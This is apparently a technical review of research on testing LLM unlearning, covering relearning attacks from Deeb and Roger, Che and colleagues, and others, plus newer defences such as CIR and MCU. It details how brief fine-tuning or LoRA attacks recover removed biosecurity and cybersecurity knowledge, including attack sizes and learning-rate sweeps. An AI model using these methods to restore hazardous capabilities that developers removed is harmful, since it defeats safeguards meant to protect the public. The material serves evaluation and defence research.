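The facts must be independent enough that someone who knew all but one of them, along with the rest of the training data, could not realistically guess the last one. For example, Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and Pac-Man came out in 1980, and neither date helps anyone guess the other.

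If unlearning has only suppressed the facts, it has suppressed the ones the attacker trains on (T) and the ones held out (V) in the same way, so training on T can bring back the answers in V too.

Accuracy on V is a practical substitute for the mutual information I(U(θ); Y), which is zero when removal is complete. The developer's aim is therefore to find the unlearning method U* that does best against the best attack:

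U* = arg min over U of [ max over attacks of E( accuracy on V of Attack(U(θ), T) ) ].

Here θ is the original model's weights, U(θ) is the model after unlearning both T and V, and E is the average over random ways of splitting the facts. A tester can only try some of the possible attacks, so the measured accuracy is a lower bound on what the best attacker could recover.

### Four sets of facts and one attack

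Deeb and Roger built four datasets. The model had learned three of them in pretraining, and they taught it the fourth by fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Facts | How the model learned them | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| MMLU | Exam questions, in ten groups of subjects with little overlap | Pretraining | Five of the ten groups |
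| WMDP-Deduped | Biosecurity and cybersecurity questions | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning | Some MMLU subjects |

The original WMDP was unsuitable because several questions rely on the same fact, and others test a skill, such as working out what a piece of code returns. The researchers removed skill questions by keyword search and near-duplicates by text similarity. Their filter kept only 785 of 3,260 questions, and most of those it removed were not duplicates. The 785 questions form five splits of 157. In each run, the attacker trains on four splits (628 questions), and the fifth is V. The other datasets use splits of the same size.

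Unlearning used plain statements, such as "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975", which GPT-4o wrote from four-choice questions. The attack and the test used the questions themselves, so the unlearning method had to remove the fact and not just suppress one way of stating it. Deeb and Roger also varied which parts of each question the attack trained on. The attack recovered the most when it trained on the question, the answer letter and the answer text together.

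They attacked every unlearning method using Lion for six epochs at each of six learning rates. They ran each attack with two choices of V, averaged the best-epoch scores from the two runs, and reported the learning rate with the highest average.

### What came back

The main tests used Llama 3 8B, Meta's model with about eight billion weights, and three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the model's error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set:

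loss = −L(forget) + α × L(retain).

A larger α protects the retain set more strongly. The second method was RMU. The third, random incorrect answer, trains the model on every wrong option as if it were true, so it would learn that Juan Carlos became king in 1971, 1973 and 1978. For the main results, the researchers set the strength of each method so that retain-set accuracy fell by no more than 5% of its original value.

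RMU and gradient difference greatly reduced accuracy on the forget set, and random incorrect answer reduced it less. The attack then brought accuracy on the three sets of pretrained facts back to nearly its original level with every method. To put a number on this, Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after the attack ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the attack.

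It was at least 88% for all the pretrained facts.

The researchers tested whether the methods failed because they also had to protect the retain set. On Years, they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the level of random guessing, and the attack still recovered a high score on V. They also attacked RMU's public release, built on a different model, and recovered most of its lost accuracy. RepNoise also failed after a wider search over learning rates and epochs.

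### Reading a recovery rate

Suppose an unlearned model scores 72% on V after the attack, and the original model scores 80% after the same attack. The recovery rate is 72 ÷ 80 = 90%. But both models would get about 25% by guessing, so a fairer comparison counts only the accuracy above that level:

(72 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25) = 47 ÷ 55 = 85%.

The correction is small when the model recovers almost everything, but it matters a lot at the other end of the scale. A model that only guesses still has a recovery rate of 25 ÷ 80 = 31%, although it has recovered nothing. That minimum changes with the original model's score:

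| Original model's accuracy after the attack | 60% | 80% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate of a model that only guesses | 42% | 31% | 26% |
| A recovery rate of 88%, corrected for guessing | 79% | 83% | 84% |
| A recovery rate of 35%, corrected for guessing | below zero | 5% | 13% |

### The birthday correction

On the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but fell below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answer.

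If the original model scored 98% on the birthdays, a rate of 35% corresponds to an accuracy of about 34%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% at best after the same kind of attack. The attack on these two methods therefore recovered little or nothing, rather than a third of the knowledge.

The first version of the study had reported recovery rates that were all above 88%, including those for birthdays. A reviewer for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, then asked whether any names appeared more than once. Some did, by accident, with a different birthday each time. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates with unique names and repeated the experiment, the attack could no longer recover most of the birthdays that gradient difference and random incorrect answer had unlearned. They do not explain why the duplicates had made recovery possible. The results for the three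 pretrained datasets did not change.

A low recovery rate could mean either that the birthdays were gone or that the attack was too weak to find them. A separate stress test makes the second explanation less likely. The researchers wanted a model that hid particular people's birthdays but certainly still contained them. They trained only the first half of the model's layers until it got 98% of the birthdays right. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the first half still held the facts. The retain set consisted of other invented birthdays, so the model couldn't simply suppress all birthdays.

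Accuracy was 35% on the birthdays to forget and 82% on those to keep. Retraining on T quickly brought accuracy on the birthdays to forget back to 83%. The attack can therefore recover invented birthdays when they are in the weights, so the low rates in the main experiment are reasonable evidence that those two methods removed most of them. However, hiding the birthdays took a long search for settings and several attempts with the final ones, and Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well the result applies to knowledge hidden in more natural ways.

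Unlearning may have removed the birthdays, but it did not remove facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively shallow changes, which later training can easily reverse. If so, an unlearning method could succeed on facts added a few hours earlier but fail on facts that appeared in many forms throughout pretraining. Tests on invented facts would then overstate how robust a method is. The problem also affects TOFU, because researchers must fine-tune a model on its fictional authors before unlearning them.

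Random birthdays may also be easy to remove because nothing else in the model depends on them. This explanation fits less well with the results for Years, where the facts came back even though the exact date of one event gives little information about any other. The evidence for a difference between pretrained and fine-tuned facts comes from a single dataset. Fine-tuned facts are not always easy to remove, since RMU left the birthdays recoverable and Hu and colleagues recovered a fictional book title on TOFU. Recovering fine-tuned facts is therefore good evidence that unlearning hid them, but failing to recover them gives little information about pretrained knowledge. Deeb and Roger recommend testing on information from pretraining.

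### Choosing the best score on the test questions

The tester picks the epoch and learning rate with the best accuracy on V and then reports that same accuracy, which biases the result upwards. A model that guesses on 157 questions scores 25% on average, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If all the scores were independent, taking the best of six epochs in each run, averaging two runs and then taking the best of six learning rates would give roughly 31% on average. The model with no knowledge of the birthdays reached almost exactly that, 31.2%. Scores from neighbouring epochs tend to be similar, so the true bias is probably smaller, but it could still explain much of that model's excess over 25%.

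Deeb and Roger select the original model's score in the same way, which raises both the top and bottom of the fraction. The two errors largely cancel when an unlearned model recovers nearly everything, but not when it recovers nothing. In that case, adding 6 points to both scores changes 25 ÷ 80 = 31% into 31 ÷ 86 = 36%, so the procedure slightly understates how well a good method has worked. A tester could avoid this by choosing the settings on one group of held-out facts and reporting the accuracy on another. With 157 questions per split, though, each group would be small and the scores noisier.

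### Newer methods under the same test

Later researchers have used the split to develop methods that do much better on it. The older methods may have failed because ordinary unlearning damages parts of the model that many facts share, as Sondej and Yang (2025) argue in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. When they unlearned "The capital of France is Paris" in a small Llama model, the change affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Training on T would then repair the shared parts, raising accuracy on V.

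To avoid changing the shared parts, CIR finds the directions in the model's activations and gradients that are common across the training text, subtracts them, and updates the weights using only what remains. Unlearning stops when the model's error on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, has risen by 0.1%.

Sondej and Yang kept the 80/20 split but changed other parts of the protocol. They used only questions with short answers and dropped those on which Llama-3.1-8B did worse than chance, because there was nothing to unlearn. After setting some questions aside for development, they had 112 on biosecurity and 165 on cybersecurity. A fifth of each leaves only about 20 to 35 held-out questions, compared with 157 in the original test. They also extended the attack from six epochs to 100 and reported the peak of a smoothed relearning curve, which reduces the effect of a single lucky epoch.

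On biosecurity, they report that CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the best earlier method they tested. The ratio is so large partly because the earlier methods barely lowered it.

Sondej and Yang blame the near-total recovery that Deeb and Roger found on the damage those researchers allowed to the retain set, which they describe as a 5% rise in the model's error. The limit was actually a 5% fall in accuracy, so it is not directly comparable to Sondej and Yang's own limit of a 0.1% rise in error. When they stopped two older methods, gradient difference and Circuit Breakers (which alters activations), at that 0.1% limit, neither lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Older methods seem to unlearn almost nothing under a strict limit and to lose most of their effect to the attack under a loose one.

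Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a related explanation. They divide a model's activations into dominant directions, along which they vary most, and minor ones, along which they vary little. Most unlearning happens along the dominant directions, and relearning reverses it there first. Their method, MCU (Minor Component Unlearning), removes the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, using the filtered WMDP questions and Years, with a 100-epoch attack on WMDP. The scores below are the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer:

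| Method | Cybersecurity, before attack | After attack | Biosecurity, before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | not attacked | 64.0% | not attacked |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% | 57.0% | 29.0% | 69.0% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

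MLP Breaking, also from Sondej and Yang, is a loss that pushes the outputs of the model's fact-storing layers away from their original directions. After cybersecurity unlearning with MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU combined, the model scored 64.7% on the general MMLU exam, compared with 65.1% for the original model and 52.8% after unlearning with RMU.

After the attack, the model treated with gradient ascent scored higher on biosecurity than the original model had before any attack. Practice on four-choice questions probably accounts for part of that score, but Xiao and colleagues did not attack the original model, so their results cannot show how much or give a recovery rate in the original sense. Dividing by the original model's unattacked score provides only a rough guide. For MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU on cybersecurity, this gives 31.6 ÷ 57.6 = 55%, or 6.6 ÷ 32.6 = 20% after subtracting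 the 25 points expected from guessing.

Xiao and colleagues report the rise in accuracy during the attack, which favours methods that start with a higher score. On Years, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 33.7% for RMU with CIR and MCU, and from 25.9% to 30.9% for MLP Breaking with the same additions. The first method has the smaller rise, but the second leaves the attacker with less knowledge. They acknowledge this problem and compare models that start at nearly the same accuracy. On cybersecurity, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 38.9% for MLP Breaking with CIR, but only from 23.9% to 32.6% when MCU was added, so the advantage of MCU remained.

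A weakness of these tests is that the attack has no sweep over learning rates. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for how much of the change along direction k the attack reverses:

recovery of direction k ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σₖ² × steps).

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, and the constant c grows with the learning rate. If an attack reverses 10% of a change, the formula predicts that ten times the learning rate or ten times as many steps would reverse 65%, provided training stays stable. The researchers argue, without running a sweep to test it, that this would not help with minor directions, because the gradients there differ from example to example and cancel out within a batch.

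They tried another attack, in which the attacker also has the original model and trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations on T. They call this strictly stronger, although anyone with the original model already has the knowledge. For MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU, it recovered more than the ordinary attack on biosecurity (28.0% compared with 26.4%) but less on cybersecurity (28.7% compared with 31.6%).

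### Low recovery without removal

A low score on V after retraining on T may not mean the knowledge is gone. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, undoing the hiding for T would not recover the facts in V. In Deeb and Roger's stress test, the attack still worked on birthdays hidden person by person, but the test covered only one model.

This risk applies particularly to CIR and MCU, because both are designed to change only directions specific to individual facts. Accuracy on V should stay low if the method has removed the facts, but also if it has only suppressed each one separately, since the attacker's facts would then have little in common with the held-out ones. Retraining on T cannot distinguish these cases, so a tester would need other attacks as well.

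The way the questions are written can also give away the answers to held-out questions. Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which the attack had raised CIR's accuracy, compared with 14% of the remaining seven. The samples are small, but an attacker who trains on four-choice questions could learn to favour long answers and improve on V without recovering any facts. The correction for guessing would not remove this gain, because it assumes that a model with no knowledge scores 25%.

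If an attack raised accuracy by teaching the model a trick, a control model that had never seen the facts would learn the same trick. *From Dormant to Deleted*, a study of relearning attacks by Siddiqui et al. (2025), uses this kind of control. Accuracy on the forget set rose for models treated with a wide variety of unlearning methods, but stayed at 50% for a model retrained from scratch without that set. Deeb and Roger had such a control only for the birthdays. A control for facts from pretraining would require another large model that had never seen them.

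The design also measures capabilities poorly. If the aim is to remove a model's ability to write code, any coding tasks the attacker trains on will teach skills that help with the held-out tasks, so T and V cannot be independent. Deeb and Roger therefore removed the skill questions from WMDP, and their results apply only to facts.

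## Attacks of fifty steps or fewer, and what data they use

The attack by Deeb and Roger makes up to six passes over 628 questions. Che, Casper and colleagues tried much smaller attacks in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). The shortest updates the weights only once. Even these small attacks recovered a large part of what most unlearning methods had seemed to remove.

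The researchers used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Gradient difference, RMU, RepNoise and TAR were four of them. The others were:

- RMU+LAT, which adds simulated attacks on the model's activations to RMU's training.
- ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject.
- RR (Representation Rerouting), another name for Circuit Breakers, which turns the activations on hazardous text away from their original directions.
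- PB&J (PullBack and proJect), which removes directions in the activations that matter a lot for the forget set and little for other text.

For each method, they trained on 1,600 excerpts from WMDP's hazardous biology papers, each up to 512 tokens long, and used WikiText as the retain set. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training. Adding the publicly released TAR v2 model brought the total to 65.

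### The nine attacks

Che and colleagues list nine fine-tuning attacks. In the table, "forget" means WMDP's hazardous biology papers and "retain" means its harmless ones. The attack that fine-tunes on WikiText also uses LoRA.

| Attack | Data | Examples | Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-1 | Forget | 400 | 16 | 2×10⁻⁵ | 2 | 50 (listed as 25) |
| Full-2 | Forget | 64 | 8 | 2×10⁻⁵ | 2 | 16 |
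| Full-3 | Retain | 64 | 64 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 2 | 2 |
| Full-4 | Retain | 64 | 64 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1 |
| LoRA-1 | Forget | 400 | 8 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 1 | 50 |
| LoRA-2 | Retain | 400 | 8 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 1 | 50 |
| LoRA-3 | Forget | 64 | 8 | 1×10⁻⁴ | 2 | 16 |
| LoRA-4 | Retain | 64 | 8 | 1×10⁻⁴ | 2 | 16 |
| Benign-1 | WikiText | 400 | 8 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 1 | 50 |

Eight of the step counts match examples × epochs ÷ batch size. For Full-1, this gives 400 × 2 ÷ 16 = 50, but the published figure is 25, which would be correct for one epoch. Either the step count or the number of epochs is wrong.

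Che and colleagues also write in the study's main text that every fine-tuning attack stays within 16 steps and 128 examples, but four of the nine in the list use 400 examples and run for up to 50 steps. (The figure of 128 may count each of 64 examples twice, once per epoch.) This discrepancy weakens their headline claim that 16 steps are enough to undo unlearning, because the strongest attack on a particular method may have been one of the longer ones. It doesn't affect the results for Full-4, which takes one step by any count.

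### What the attacks recovered

To compare the methods before any attack, Che and colleagues calculated an unlearning score:

unlearning score = (drop in WMDP accuracy − drop in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP accuracy − 25%).

General ability is a weighted average of scores on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and AGIEval, and on MT-Bench, which requires written answers and counts for half. A score of 1 means that the model performs at chance on WMDP and has lost no general ability. The table shows the best-scoring version from each method. The tampering attacks include fine-tuning, pruning weights and altering activations.

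| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP biology before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Recovery rate, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% | – |
| RR | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% | 89% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% | 100% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% | 85% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% | 87% |
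| RMU+LAT | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% | 85% |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% | 91% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% | 24% |

The last column takes each model's accuracy after its best tampering attack, subtracts the 25% expected from guessing, and divides by the original model's margin over guessing, which is 71 − 25 = 46 points. RR had the best unlearning score, and the five prompt attacks recovered at most two points of its accuracy. Tampering, which requires access to the weights, recovered 40 points and brought RR to 89% of the original model's margin. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of a full and a LoRA attack did at least as well as the best prompt attack.

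Attacks recovered more than 30 points of accuracy on every unlearning method that kept the model useful. Full-4, a single update on 64 harmless biology excerpts, raised accuracy by more than 25 points on six of the eight methods. The excerpts contain at most 32,768 tokens in total (64 × 512).

Only one of the nine attacks raised TAR's accuracy by more than 10 points. (The table shows a rise of 8, probably because it covers only one full and one LoRA attack.) Che and colleagues give TAR little credit for this because its answers were barely fluent, scoring 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.8 for the original model. Unlearning lowered its WMDP accuracy by 42 points and its general ability by 38, so its unlearning score is (42 − 38) ÷ 45 = 0.09. But a damaged model doesn't always resist relearning. Gradient difference left the model with a similar MT-Bench score, 1.3, and relearning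 still brought its WMDP accuracy back to 67%.

### Comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA

Neither full fine-tuning nor LoRA was the stronger attack on every model. Che and colleagues grouped the attacks by which models they worked on and found that full fine-tuning and LoRA were less alike than prompt attacks and activation attacks. Testing with only one of the two fine-tuning methods can therefore miss a weakness.

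Full fine-tuning and LoRA attacks are hard to compare for efficiency because they usually differ in other settings too. The closest match in the list is Full-2 and LoRA-3, which use the same number of forget-set excerpts, the same batch size and 16 steps each, but LoRA-3's learning rate is five times as high. LoRA attacks often use higher rates because one of the two added matrices, B, starts at zero. This makes the other matrix's gradient zero at the first step, so only B changes.

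Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that LoRA recovered forgotten facts about TOFU's fictional authors faster than full fine-tuning did. Their learning rate for LoRA was 1×10⁻⁴, 50 times the 2×10⁻⁶ they used for full fine-tuning. LoRA may be the better attack, or the learning rate for full fine-tuning may have been too low. Running both at several learning rates would distinguish these explanations.

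### Attack data that cannot teach the answers

An attack that trains on the forget set mainly measures how fast the model relearns, which means little without a control model. If the attack data doesn't contain the answers, recovery shows that the knowledge was still in the weights.

Full-4 is a good example because it trains on harmless papers. Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

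k + (1 − k) ÷ 4.

To go from 25% to 50% while guessing on the rest, the model must know the answers to a third of WMDP's 1,273 biosecurity questions, or about 424. If it learned them from the attack, it would have to learn between six and seven answers from each of the 64 excerpts, all in one update. It is much more likely that the model already had the knowledge. The attack data consists of papers rather than four-choice questions, so the model also can't have learned a test-taking trick such as picking the longest option.

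However, some WMDP questions may need only ordinary biology. If unlearning suppressed that knowledge along with the hazardous material, training on harmless biology papers could restore it and raise the score. The recovered knowledge was still in the model, but part of it may not be hazardous. A control model that knows ordinary biology but has never seen the hazardous papers would show how much of the score comes from ordinary biology.

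The WikiText attack is a weaker test than its description as unrelated text suggests, because Che and colleagues had already used WikiText as the retain set during unlearning. They had just trained the models to behave normally on it, so fine-tuning on it again had little error left to correct. The pattern of the attack's successes resembled that of pruning and some of the prompt attacks more than that of the other fine-tuning attacks.

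Hu and colleagues checked whether their attack data could itself teach the answers. In their TOFU experiment, the attack data mentions one book by each author and the test asks for the others. As a control, they took a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never learned about these authors and fine-tuned it on the attack data alone. It named none of the other books after 30, 48 or 60 steps. After the same training, the unlearned model succeeded on 40%, 30% and 20% of the tests, so the attack must have drawn on something left in that model.

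They also tested an attacker with no access to the forget set. They chose 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same subjects, and had GPT-4 write general background from the articles. They then used a language model to remove anything that gave away an answer. To measure recovery, they asked the model 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, averaged 5.92 before unlearning. The table shows the results of unlearning with LoRA and then relearning on the background text.

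| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | 1.00 | 5.08 |

NPO treats the text to forget as an answer the model should avoid giving. All three methods ended up at nearly the same score, close to the original model's.

How much an attack recovers depends on how closely its data relates to the forgotten material. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared several times, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They relearned on passages that stop at "Anthony", so the attack data never contains the pair.

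| Relearning steps | Recovery if the pair appeared once in each list | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The original model had memorised all of these lists, but 17 attack steps recovered only the pairs that often appeared together in its training data. With other attack data, recovery ranged from 9% for gibberish to 20% for lists of women's names. So an attack can fail because its data is too weakly related to the knowledge, even when the knowledge is still in the model.

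### Shared wording and shared topic

In BLUR, a benchmark for relearning attacks, text on the forgotten subject recovered the most knowledge, text on a neighbouring subject less, and "Lorem ipsum" filler the least, which seemed to support choosing related data by topic. Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison and found two problems with it. Each attack lasted one epoch, so larger datasets got more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a score taken at the end of the epoch could miss the peak.

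Within each benchmark, they trained on every dataset for the same number of steps: nine for WMDP, 30 for Harry Potter trivia, and four for RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. They scored the model after each step and reported its highest score. Most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. On Harry Potter trivia, training on filler text recovered about as much knowledge as training on passages about Harry.

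They then tested another explanation, that recovery depends on how similar the sentences are. They used Llama-2-7B-chat trained on all of TOFU's 200 authors and unlearned ten of them. The test gives details such as an author's place and date of birth and asks for the full name. One attack set contained all the other questions about the same ten authors. The other asked for the full names of authors that the model was meant to remember, in nearly the same words as the test. The researchers measured similarity as

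1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other ÷ length of the longer sentence).

The questions about other authors scored 0.45 on average, and those about the same authors scored 0.23. Under each of three unlearning methods, training on the similarly worded questions recovered more names. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on the questions about the same authors recovered nothing, while a few updates on the similarly worded questions brought names back.

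This is surprising because the questions about the same authors contain the missing names. For example, one question is where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the test is to name an author born in Kuwait City. Yoon and colleagues therefore checked whether either set could teach the answers by running both attacks on a model trained on TOFU without the ten authors. That model produced none of the names at any checkpoint up to 47 steps.

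Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the stock phrase in the answers, "The full name of the author is", and has less effect on the names themselves. Training on the phrase with other authors restores it, and the model then gives the right name. To test this, they had GPT-4o rephrase the questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning, the similarly worded attack did not recover the names.

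The finding may not apply as strongly to ordinary knowledge. The test covers ten invented authors, and the questions about them are unusually uniform. The similarity measure counts shared characters, so it cannot distinguish similar grammar from similar vocabulary. The similarly worded questions also came from data the model had already trained on, which could have helped the attack.

Deeb and Roger recovered the most when their attack trained on complete questions and answers. Attacks like those of Che and colleagues, which train on papers and then test on four-choice questions, may therefore understate what an attacker could recover with question-and-answer data, even if the questions were about something else.

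### Recovering forgotten images from the retain set

Siddiqui et al. studied image classifiers because they could retrain these from scratch and so have an exact control. They trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs and then unlearned 500 unusual pictures of airplanes, which a network tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. Several unlearning methods reduced accuracy on these pictures to about 50%, similar to the retrained network's accuracy.

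The researchers then fine-tuned each network on the retain set only, so the attack used none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% for networks treated with Circuit Breakers, random relabelling and SCRUB, a method that pushes the network's outputs on the forget set away from the original ones. The retrained network started at just under 50% and barely changed. More training on ordinary pictures therefore does not teach a network to recognise the unusual ones, so the treated networks must have kept something from the forgotten pictures.

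When Siddiqui et al. added 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures to the attack, the retrained network also improved slightly, because learning some unusual airplanes helps a little with others. When they chose unusual pictures from all ten classes instead, the retrained network didn't improve, because the pictures had too little in common.

The test needed unusual pictures because the retrained network was already nearly perfect on typical or randomly picked airplanes. Bringing an unlearned network to nearly 100% on those airplanes would not be evidence that an attack had recovered knowledge, because a network that had never seen the pictures would do just as well.

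The attack ran for ten epochs over about 49,500 pictures, which is roughly 3,900 steps if the researchers kept the batch size of 128 from the original training. The attacker also needs the original training data, which developers of open-weight language models often do not release. The researchers recovered somewhat less with test pictures that the network hadn't seen, especially when the attack included few or none of the forgotten pictures. Recovery therefore depends partly on reusing the original training data.

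Siddiqui et al. suggest that some unlearning methods were easy to reverse by fine-tuning because they had moved the weights only a short distance from the original. Methods that moved the weights further were generally harder to reverse, but they also lowered accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Applying TAR as an extra stage after unlearning added no resistance.

### Why a failed short attack shows little

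A large recovery after 16 steps is hard to explain unless the model still had the knowledge. A failed attack doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the learning rate may have been too low, the data poorly chosen or the training too short.

Suppose a 16-step attack brings out hidden knowledge 60% of the time, and produces an equally large rise in a model without the knowledge 1% of the time. A tester who starts with even odds that the knowledge is hidden should be about 98% sure after a success, since 60 ÷ (60 + 1) = 0.98. After a failure, the probability is still 40 ÷ (40 + 99) = 0.29. To bring it down to about 5%, the attack would have to find hidden knowledge 95% of the time.

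| Chance that the attack brings out hidden knowledge | Probability of hiding after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 41% |
| 60% | 98% | 29% |
| 95% | 99% | 5% |

Even a weak attack gives convincing evidence that a model kept the knowledge if it succeeds, provided that it rarely succeeds on a model without the knowledge. When an attack fails, how strongly this suggests that the knowledge is gone depends almost entirely on how strong the attack is.

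The failure of a short attack can be misleading, as TAR shows. At least three of the four LoRA attacks by Che and colleagues failed to raise TAR's accuracy by 10 points, but longer LoRA attacks defeat it. Under full fine-tuning, TAR seemed to hold for about 500 steps before some runs broke it, so a 50-step test would have covered only a tenth of that period.

Che and colleagues also list only one learning rate for each of the nine attacks, and only three different rates in all. These attacks were enough to show that seven of the eight methods had left the knowledge in the model. For TAR, they show only that it resisted most attacks of up to 50 steps at those settings.

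When an attack fails to recover the knowledge, a longer run is stronger evidence that the knowledge is gone. When an attack succeeds, a longer run can be weaker evidence that the knowledge was still in the model, because thousands of steps on the whole forget set can teach a model the subject from scratch, while 16 steps on 64 excerpts can teach it very little.

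## Relearning curves with ten learning rates and a control model

Long attacks on the whole forget set need a control model, and training one for a large language model would take as much compute as training the model itself. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by training their own small language models. For each model that had learned the forget set, they trained a control that had not. They then ran the same 500-step attack on both at ten learning rates and compared the whole relearning curves.

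A control model also lets researchers test skills, which Deeb and Roger had to leave out. Practice on some tasks helps both the unlearned model and the control with other tasks, so when researchers attack both in the same way, only the difference between them counts as recovery.

### An English-Korean model and an arithmetic model

Lee and colleagues used two tasks, with scaled-down versions of Google's Gemma 2 models.

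| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | About 100 million | About 300 million |
| Retain set | English web text | Addition and subtraction |
| Forget set | Korean web text | Multiplication and division |
| Training of the original model | 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean | All four operations mixed with English, about 100 million tokens |
| Training of the control | The same amount of English only | Addition, subtraction and English, about 100 million tokens |
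| Score | Loss on unseen text | Accuracy on problems set aside for testing |

The loss measures how little probability the model assigns to the token (word fragment) that comes next. A loss of L equals that of guessing evenly among e^L tokens. The original language model had a loss of 3.47 on Korean, equivalent to guessing among about 32 tokens, and 4.94 on English, or about 140 tokens. It was poor at both languages by the standards of commercial models.

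The arithmetic problems appear as equations and as short word problems about marbles or cookies. The model multiplies only numbers from 1 to 20, so there are 20 × 20 = 400 multiplication facts and 400 division facts. An attack can show the model most of these in a single run. The test holds out no facts from the attacker, so it measures how fast the model relearns.

### The best attack at every step

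The language attack trains on eight Korean passages of up to 2,048 tokens at each step, or about 8 million tokens in 500 steps. That is 250 times as much text as the one-step attack by Che and colleagues could use, but less than 1% of the Korean that the original model saw in pretraining. The arithmetic attack trains on about 2 million tokens, mixing one part multiplication and division with three parts English.

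Lee and colleagues ran each attack at ten learning rates: 1×10⁻³, 7×10⁻⁴, 4×10⁻⁴, 1×10⁻⁴, 7×10⁻⁵, 5×10⁻⁵, 1×10⁻⁵, 7×10⁻⁶, 4×10⁻⁶ and 1×10⁻⁶. The highest is a thousand times the lowest, whereas the three rates Che and colleagues used span a factor of five. Lee and colleagues scored the model every five steps, which gives 100 points on each curve.

From the ten curves they drew a worst-case curve, which takes the attacker's best score at each step:

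W(t) = max over η of S(η, t).

S(η, t) is the score after t steps at learning rate η. For Korean, where a lower loss is better for the attacker, the curve takes the minimum. An invented example with three learning rates shows how it works:

| Learning rate | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×10⁻³ | 2% | 10% | 35% | 70% |
| 1×10⁻⁴ | 12% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| 1×10⁻⁵ | 5% | 14% | 22% | 38% |
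| Worst-case curve | 12% | 40% | 50% | 70% |

The highest rate disrupts the model at first and then overtakes the others. The worst-case curve therefore comes from the run at 1×10⁻⁴ up to step 100, where it scores 50%, and from the run at 1×10⁻³ by step 500, where it scores 70%. Each point on the curve is the score of an attacker who has that many steps and has found the best learning rate for them. A tester who ran only 1×10⁻⁴ would report 55% at the end, 15 points below the worst case.

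The control needs the same sweep because its best learning rate may be different. Suppose the control learns fastest at 1×10⁻³ and the unlearned model at 1×10⁻⁴. A tester who attacked both at 1×10⁻⁴ would understate how much the control can learn and mistake part of the difference for hidden knowledge. A tester who used only 1×10⁻³ might miss the hidden knowledge entirely.

Choosing the best of many noisy scores should add little bias here, because each language score averages over 500,000 tokens. But the worst-case curve can understate what an attacker could recover. If every run peaks at step 300 and then gets worse, the curve falls too, although an attacker with 500 steps could stop at 300 and keep that model. Plotting the highest point reached so far would fix this.

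The sweep varies only the learning rate, and every run reaches its full rate after one step of warm-up. The longer warm-up that broke TAR would probably matter less here, because none of the methods below is designed to make an attack's first steps damaging.

### Copying the control's outputs

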